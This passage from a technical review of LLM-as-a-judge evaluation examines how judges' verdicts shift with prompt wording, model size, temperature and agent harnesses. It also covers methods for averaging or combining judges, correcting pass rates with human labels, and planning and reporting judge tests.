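Li, Dou and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable judges are more robust to changes in the rubric. Their two Qwen3 judges provide the clearest comparison because they belong to the same family. Across four rubric changes and four datasets, the 32B model had a lower flip rate than the 8B model in 13 of 16 comparisons, a higher rate in two and the same rate in one.

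Bellibatlu and colleagues reach a different conclusion using three Qwen3 judges. Each cell in the table gives the agreement between two wordings of the instruction, followed by the wording effect. A dash replaces the wording effect where repeat agreement was below 0.90.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.852, −0.060 | 0.888, −0.042 | 0.952, −0.044 |
| Coherence | 0.560, – | 0.576, – | 0.704, −0.272 |
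| Relevance | 0.870, −0.032 | 0.932, −0.004 | 0.952, −0.036 |
| Preference | 0.769, – | 0.869, −0.050 | 0.954, −0.027 |

The wording effect did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues say that size did not predict stability. But agreement between wordings and agreement between repeated runs both rose with size on all four tasks. On coherence, agreement between repeated runs rose from 0.728 to 0.780 to 0.976.

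Noise correction can therefore explain much of the dispute. Li, Dou and colleagues did not subtract noise, so a judge can achieve a lower flip rate by being more repeatable as well as by ignoring irrelevant changes. In JudgeSense, the larger Qwen3 judges were clearly more repeatable, but not clearly less sensitive to wording. The larger judge is still the better choice for a team that only needs the same score under either prompt.

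Results from another pair of judges in JudgeSense support Li, Dou and colleagues, even after noise correction. Llama 3.3 70B had a smaller wording effect than Llama 3.1 8B on all four tasks, including −0.220 compared with −0.332 on coherence. Both had repeat agreement above 0.92 throughout, so noise is unlikely to be hiding a large effect in either. However, the 70B model is from a later release, and its newer training may account for some of the improvement.

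Which judges change the most scores also depends on the kind of prompt change. When Li, Dou and colleagues added a full-mark reference answer to the prompt on BiGGen Bench, the order of the judges reversed. GPT-4o changed the most scores (45.5%), followed by DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral Small 24B (35.4%). A reference answer contains useful information, so the stronger judges may have made more use of it. The same ability could make a strong judge more vulnerable to misleading information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, two of the most capable judges tested, had the largest drops in the experiment with earlier scores.

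The three Llama judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested showed no steady trend with size. The 3B model's scores fell the most and the mid-sized 8B model's fell the least. But the confidence intervals for the two larger models overlap almost completely, so the results would also fit a simpler pattern in which only the smallest model is clearly affected. With only three models, each from a different release, we can't tell which pattern is right.

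Size doesn't reliably predict position bias either. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from an even split between first and second answers by 0.2 percentage points, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 12.5. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern, with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini off by 1.3 points and GPT-5.4 by 8.3. These gaps also show that testing another model from the same family is a poor substitute for testing the judge itself, even though the two models don't count as independent evidence.

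### Shared directions inside judges

Similar internal representations could explain why a bias shifts verdicts the same way in different judges. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, September 2026) examined this by editing the internal activity of 41 open-weight judges. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a property, such as answer length, from these numbers. The classifier's weights define a direction in the activations, and adding or removing that direction while the judge runs shows whether it affects the verdict.

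Removing the length direction changed the measured bias toward longer answers from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. For position bias, the researchers switched off a few attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that directions found in one judge shifted the scores of another. They conclude that judges share the geometry of position and length biases, although each judge encodes it in its own coordinates. This is suggestive, but they do not report how large the shift between judges was. The finding is also limited to these two biases, so it does not show that judges respond alike to rewording or to earlier scores.

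In a related test in the same study, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations of 49 judges to predict which answer people preferred, then applied it to a judge outside that group. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better, the classifier agreed with people 7.7 percentage points more often than the judge's own verdicts did. It did 0.7 points worse than the judge on JudgeBench and 3.1 points worse on RewardBench 2. Some patterns in judges' activations evidently carry over to other judges, but how useful they are depends on the task.

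### One model in two settings

A result may not hold even for the same model when it is run differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 became much less repeatable on coherence inside an agent harness, with smaller drops on the other three tasks. They also ran newer versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in the harness on two of the tasks. The table gives repeat agreement.

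| Task | Haiku 4.5, direct | Haiku 4.5, harness | Sonnet, harness | Opus, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Coherence | 0.998 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.848 |
| Relevance | 0.990 | 0.829 | – | – |
| Preference | 0.965 | 0.881 | – | – |

All three judges gave much less repeatable scores on coherence than on factuality, so the harness seems to have the most effect on tasks with many close calls.

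The researchers ruled out missing replies, unreadable replies and accidental differences between the repeated prompts. The two likely causes that remain are the temperature, which the harness does not let the tester set, and the other items in each batch of fifty, which could influence a score. Running the direct API once at a higher temperature and once with batches of fifty would test each cause separately.

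Some changes of setting matter less. JudgeSense also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through two hosting companies, and the model's agreement between wordings differed by less than 0.02 from one host to the other on every task, although the two may not have been serving exactly the same release.

### When to retest

A known direction is a good reason to test for an effect, but a team should measure the size on its own judge. It should repeat its sensitivity test whenever one of these changes:

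- the judge model or its version, even if the new one comes from the same vendor
- the way the model runs, including the temperature, reasoning setting, batch size and any agent harness
- the task, the criterion or the scale
- the evaluation prompt, if the change goes beyond the wordings already tested

The task belongs on the list because a judge can do well on one task and badly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with the correct labels. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Most judges' results on MT-Bench were very close together, which exaggerates changes in rank. But Llama's kappa also fell from 0.465 on MT-Bench to 0.283 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.489 to 0.875.

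A provider can also update a model without changing its name. To detect this, a team can store the judge's verdicts on 100 items and send the same prompts again at regular intervals. If the judge normally differs from its stored verdicts on 5% of items, it would differ on ten or more of the 100 by chance only about 3% of the time, so a result that high is a good reason to run the full test. A lower result doesn't rule out a change in sensitivity, because an update can change how the judge responds to a different wording without changing its verdicts on the current prompt.

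## Reducing instability and reporting what remains

Any single wording of a judge's instruction biases some of its verdicts. The usual remedy is to combine verdicts from several wordings, several judges or both.

### Averaging over wordings

Suppose the score for an answer varies between equivalent wordings with variance w, and between repeats of the same wording with variance e. The variance of an average of n calls depends on how the team spends them:

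- n repeats of one wording: w + e/n
- one call with each of n wordings: (w + e)/n

If the variance in scores is 0.16 between wordings (w) and 0.09 between repeated calls with the same wording (e), four calls with one wording leave a standard deviation of 0.43 points. One call with each of four wordings leaves 0.25. Repeating a prompt any number of times never removes the effect of its wording. Neither method removes an error that all the wordings share, such as a preference for long answers.

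Subasic and colleagues tested several ways of combining their five wordings on the three datasets with public human ratings. One method, which they call plurality, keeps a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Average of five | Majority score, other items dropped | Majority score, average for other items |
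|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The 0.63 and the figure for averaging cover different items, so they aren't directly comparable. Items on which the wordings agree are probably easier to judge, so any method would do better on them. In the last column, which keeps every item, the majority rule does better than averaging on Upheld and worse on the other two datasets. Even on Upheld, the paper reports the same 95% interval for both methods, 0.48 to 0.62. Averaging is simpler when every item needs a score. Dropping items makes sense if people then judge them, and the team should report how many it dropped.

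Averaging the five scores beat the original prompt on all three datasets, though some of the gain probably comes from the finer scores that averaging allows. Taking the most common of the five scores instead gave correlations of only 0.44 to 0.47, no better overall than one prompt. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare five wordings with five repeats of one wording, so the experiment can't show how much the variety of wordings contributed.

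Combining verdicts from different prompt wordings reportedly gave more reliable results than combining verdicts from different models. But one model can make the same mistake under five different wordings, so this result is a weak argument against adding a second judge.

### Selective aggregation and its cost

Five calls per item are expensive, and many items don't need them. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict will match the majority of the five verdicts. If it predicts a match, the system accepts the first verdict. Otherwise, the system calls the judge with more wordings until three verdicts agree or it has used all five, which takes 4.247 calls on average.

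They calculate an overall cost of 1.99 calls per item:

0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.247 = 1.99

The 0.6942 is the share of stable items that the classifier correctly accepts, but the formula applies it to all items. On tasks with more than two possible scores, only 44% of first verdicts matched a majority. The classifier detects 85.06% of the unstable items, which gives these shares of the total:

| First verdict | System accepts it | System makes more calls |
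|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority (44%) | 30.5% | 13.5% |
| Does not match (56%) | 8.4% | 47.6% |

The system stops after one call on 38.9% of items and continues on 61.1%. The expected cost is therefore 0.389 + 0.611 × 4.247, or about 3.0 calls. Compared with always making five, the saving is 40% rather than the reported 60%. (An appendix defines the classifier's labels the other way round. Under that definition the cost is about 2.5 calls, but the classifier misses 31% of the unstable items.)

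Even with the extra calls, no score reached a majority on 41% of items, about three-quarters of the unstable ones. Sending those items to a person may be a better use of the budget than trying a fourth or fifth prompt wording.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) frames this problem as dividing a fixed number of calls among items whose scores vary by different amounts. An item whose scores have twice the standard deviation needs four times as many calls for the same precision. Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation from a few pilot calls.

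### Repeated sampling and a sharper criterion

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests cheap ways to improve LLM judges on RewardBench 2. Each of the 1,753 examples has one correct answer and three worse ones, and the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10. The judge succeeds only if it scores the correct answer higher than all three others, so a tie for the top score counts as a failure. The judges were models from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Claude 4.6 families, with reasoning turned off.

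| Judge and method | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one sample | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one sample, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight samples | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight samples, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight samples, added criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight samples, added criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

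Taking eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and three samples achieved about 70% of that gain. Much of the gain may come from breaking ties, since the tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If all the broken ties, about 16% of the examples, were between the correct answer and one other, flipping a coin would have added about 8 points. A team that already breaks ties some other way should expect a smaller improvement.

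The added criterion was one sentence chosen for the type of question, such as an instruction to check that the mathematical reasoning is valid. It cost almost nothing, but it changes what the judge has to assess, so it does more than reword the prompt. Choosing it also requires knowing the type of question in advance.

Lail and Markham tried using the variation between a small judge's samples to decide when to call a larger one. It predicted errors only weakly, with an AUC of 0.60. The AUC is the chance that a wrong verdict shows more variation than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sampling the small judge eight times was cheaper and more accurate than the low-budget version of this method.

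### A scored example as a deliberate anchor

The same study used anchoring deliberately, adding a different question to the prompt, along with an answer and the score GPT-5.4 itself had given it, as a fixed point on the scale. With one sample, this raised accuracy by one to two points. An example of a poor answer worked slightly better than a good one (73.8% compared with 72.4%), and an example from a different type of question worked as well as one from the same type. With eight samples, the benefit disappeared (81.7% with the poor example and 81.5% without any).

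RewardBench 2 can't show whether the example distorts the scores themselves. All four answers to a question get the same example, so if the example lowered every score by a point, the winner would not change. A team that accepts answers above a cutoff needs to check separately how the example changes its pass rate.

### Why temperature 0 is not a remedy

Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable but can also make it more sensitive to wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 40 pairs of answers, 48 wordings, both answer orders and four repeats of each combination. For Qwen3.6 27B, moving from temperature 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagree from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised the size of the wording effect, averaged over the two answer orders, from 0.011 to 0.054. Without a correction for noise, sensitivity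 looked the same at both temperatures. Gemma 4 31B showed a smaller increase, and both results held on 320 new items.

The likely reason is the masking effect of noise: temperature 0 turns a slight preference under each wording into a fixed verdict.

A higher temperature may work better for a team that averages several calls. In Lail and Markham's tests, eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature 0, but from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1.

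The rule for ties can also change the conclusion. Feng and colleagues combined four votes on each pair of answers, two for each order of presentation, so a judge that always picks the first answer produces a two-to-two tie. Lowering Qwen's temperature increased the rate of such ties by about 20 percentage points. Treating ties as abstentions instead of breaking them with a coin flip changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 points.

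Voting isn't always better than a single call. In five settings, the researchers used earlier measurements to choose between the two, and the chosen method beat the other by an average of 5.9 points on new items.

### Combining several judges

Different judges can correct one another's mistakes, although they share enough errors that nine judges may carry little more information than two. A simple average also gives a weak judge the same influence as a strong one. Li and colleagues, who built the judge-selection system in *Who Judges the Judge?*, compared several combinations of ten judges on whether answers stuck to their source documents. Kendall's τ with human scores was:

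- 0.58 for the average of all ten judges
- 0.63 for the best single judge, GPT-OSS 120B
- 0.65 for an average with fixed weights learned from human scores
- 0.68 for their system, which predicts each judge's reliability on each item and uses only the most reliable ones

The fixed weights achieved most of the improvement over the simple average using a much simpler method. Both methods need human scores for training, and the reliability predictions transferred only partly to new subject areas.

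In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a preference score from the scores of ten judges, each with its own rubric. They then distorted the judges' scores to make them harsher, more generous or less extreme. A simple average of the judges' scores lost up to 40% of its R², the share of variation in the preference scores that it explained, while the trained models stayed fairly stable.

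The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained the combinations on the distorted scores, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose a learned formula gives judge A a weight of 0.7 and judge B a weight of 0.3, and an update raises all of A's scores by one point. The learned score rises by 0.7, while a simple average rises by only 0.5. Retraining fixes this by subtracting 0.7 from the learned score. It can also undo any distortion that keeps A's scores in the same order, but it can't recover the difference between items that A used to score differently and now scores the same.

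The training scores in this study came from a language model playing 14 personas, so the results are weak evidence about human preferences. The harmlessness judge had one of the smallest influences on the combined score, so a team that combines safety judges should check that the learned weights haven't made any of them irrelevant.

Access to token probabilities can also help. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a learned combination of the scores that the judges wrote out had an average Spearman correlation of 0.263. Adding expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, raised the correlation to 0.367.

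### Correcting a pass rate

Combining verdicts makes them steadier, but the result can still be biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from medical testing to correct the share of answers that a judge passes. It requires two numbers from a set of answers with human labels: the sensitivity, s, which is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the specificity, c, which is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of new answers, the corrected estimate is:

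(p + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Suppose s is 0.9, c is 0.7 and half the answers are good. The judge passes 45% of all answers correctly and another 15% wrongly, for a raw pass rate of 60%. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 50%. This judge also shrinks differences between systems, so a true improvement of 10 points shows up as only 6 points.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in s and c. With t for the corrected estimate, n for the number of new answers, and g and b for the numbers of good and bad answers with human labels, the variance is approximately:

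[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/g] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

With 1,000 new answers and 100 labeled answers of each kind, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An interval based only on the raw verdicts would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true value. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correct interval would narrow only to about 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

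Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in one example. But the raw pass rate in that example is 30%, so the corrected estimate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. When half the answers are good, the formula above gives about 640 labels, divided equally between the groups. Fewer labels are needed if more of them go to the group that adds the most uncertainty.

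The correction still works if the new answers are better or worse overall than the labeled ones, as long as s and c stay the same. That condition fails if the judge favors its own answers or familiar wording, so a comparison of two systems needs labeled answers from both. Changing the judge's prompt also requires new estimates of s and c.

Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. If s and c are equal and half the answers are good, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected judge to be more precise than the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the study's general version of this condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

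### A test plan for one judge

Suppose a team wants a judge to score summaries from 1 to 5 and plans to release those that score at least 4. The team writes three alternative versions of its planned instruction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires such variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted text, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. Two people confirm that the question is the same in all four versions.

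| Stage | Summaries | Wordings | Repeats | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure noise and wording effect | 400 | 4 | 2 | 3,200 |
| Check that real errors lower the score | 100 | 4 | 1 | 400 |
| Confirm the chosen setup | 400 new ones | 4 | 2 | 3,200 |

The summaries should be a random sample of the team's real work. For the second stage, someone takes 100 good summaries and adds to each an error that should make it fail. People also label the 400 summaries in the last stage, which lets the team calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for later use. A pairwise judge would need twice as many calls, to cover both orders of each pair.

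The team converts each score to pass (P) or fail (F), because it will act on that decision. Suppose two calls under each of the four wordings give one summary PP, PP, PF and FF. The repeated calls agree for three of the four wordings, a rate of 0.75. Of the 24 possible pairs of calls with different wordings, 10 agree, a rate of 0.417. The wording effect for this summary is the second rate minus the first, 0.417 − 0.75 = −0.333. The team averages this effect over all the summaries and calculates an interval by resampling whole summaries. With 400 summaries and a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval extends about 0.025 on each side, which is narrow enough for the limits below.

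| Result | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Repeat agreement is below 0.90 | Block the judge. Average three calls and test again. |
| The interval for the wording effect extends below −0.05 | Block any single wording. Test an average over several. |
| The judge passes more than 10 of the 100 faulty summaries under any wording | Block the judge. Change the rubric or the model. |
| Two systems change order between wordings | Report no winner. |
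| The interval for a corrected pass rate includes the release threshold | Postpone the release and collect more human labels. |

Bellibatlu and colleagues use the 0.90 limit. The other limits are examples, and a team should set its own before seeing any results, based on how much harm a wrong release would do.

The team can also use the first 3,200 calls to test whether averaging across wordings helps. It averages the scores from wordings 1 and 2, does the same for 3 and 4, and treats each pair as a single wording. If the pass-or-fail decisions agree almost as often between the pairs as between repeats, averaging has worked. The team also needs to decide whether to round the averages, because 3.75 would otherwise fail a cutoff of 4.

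The last stage uses new summaries because the best of several setups usually looks better on the data used to choose it than it really is. However, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if a judge systematically favors one system, only adding judges reduces that error, not adding items such as summaries.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the evaluation and see how far its conclusion depends on the judge. The report should therefore state:

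- the exact prompt, including the rubric, any examples and every alternative wording
- the model's full version name, the provider and the dates of the runs
- the temperature, reasoning setting, batch size and caching
- the score range, how the software extracts a score, and whether it uses written scores or token probabilities
- the rules for ties, refusals and unreadable replies, with the number of each
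- repeat agreement and the wording effect for each task separately, with intervals and the number of items
- the number of human labels and the judge's sensitivity and specificity
- which data the team used to choose the setup and which to confirm it

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adds the full distribution of scores, the average signed error, and how many items cross the cutoff as it moves. These figures show when a judge ranks answers well but scores them all too high. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also recommends reporting whether the model judged other models' outputs or annotated existing text.

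For the summaries, the main result might read: "The judge passed 60% of 1,000 new summaries. After correcting this rate with 400 human labels (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.90), we estimate that 62.5% are acceptable (95% interval 57% to 68%). Repeated calls gave the same decision on 96% of test summaries, and the wording effect was −0.02 (−0.035 to −0.005)."

Yagubyan found that, over 50 repeats, measurement error made up 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1 mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o mini's. When judges are this noisy, single scores of 8 for one answer and 9 for another are not evidence that the second is better.
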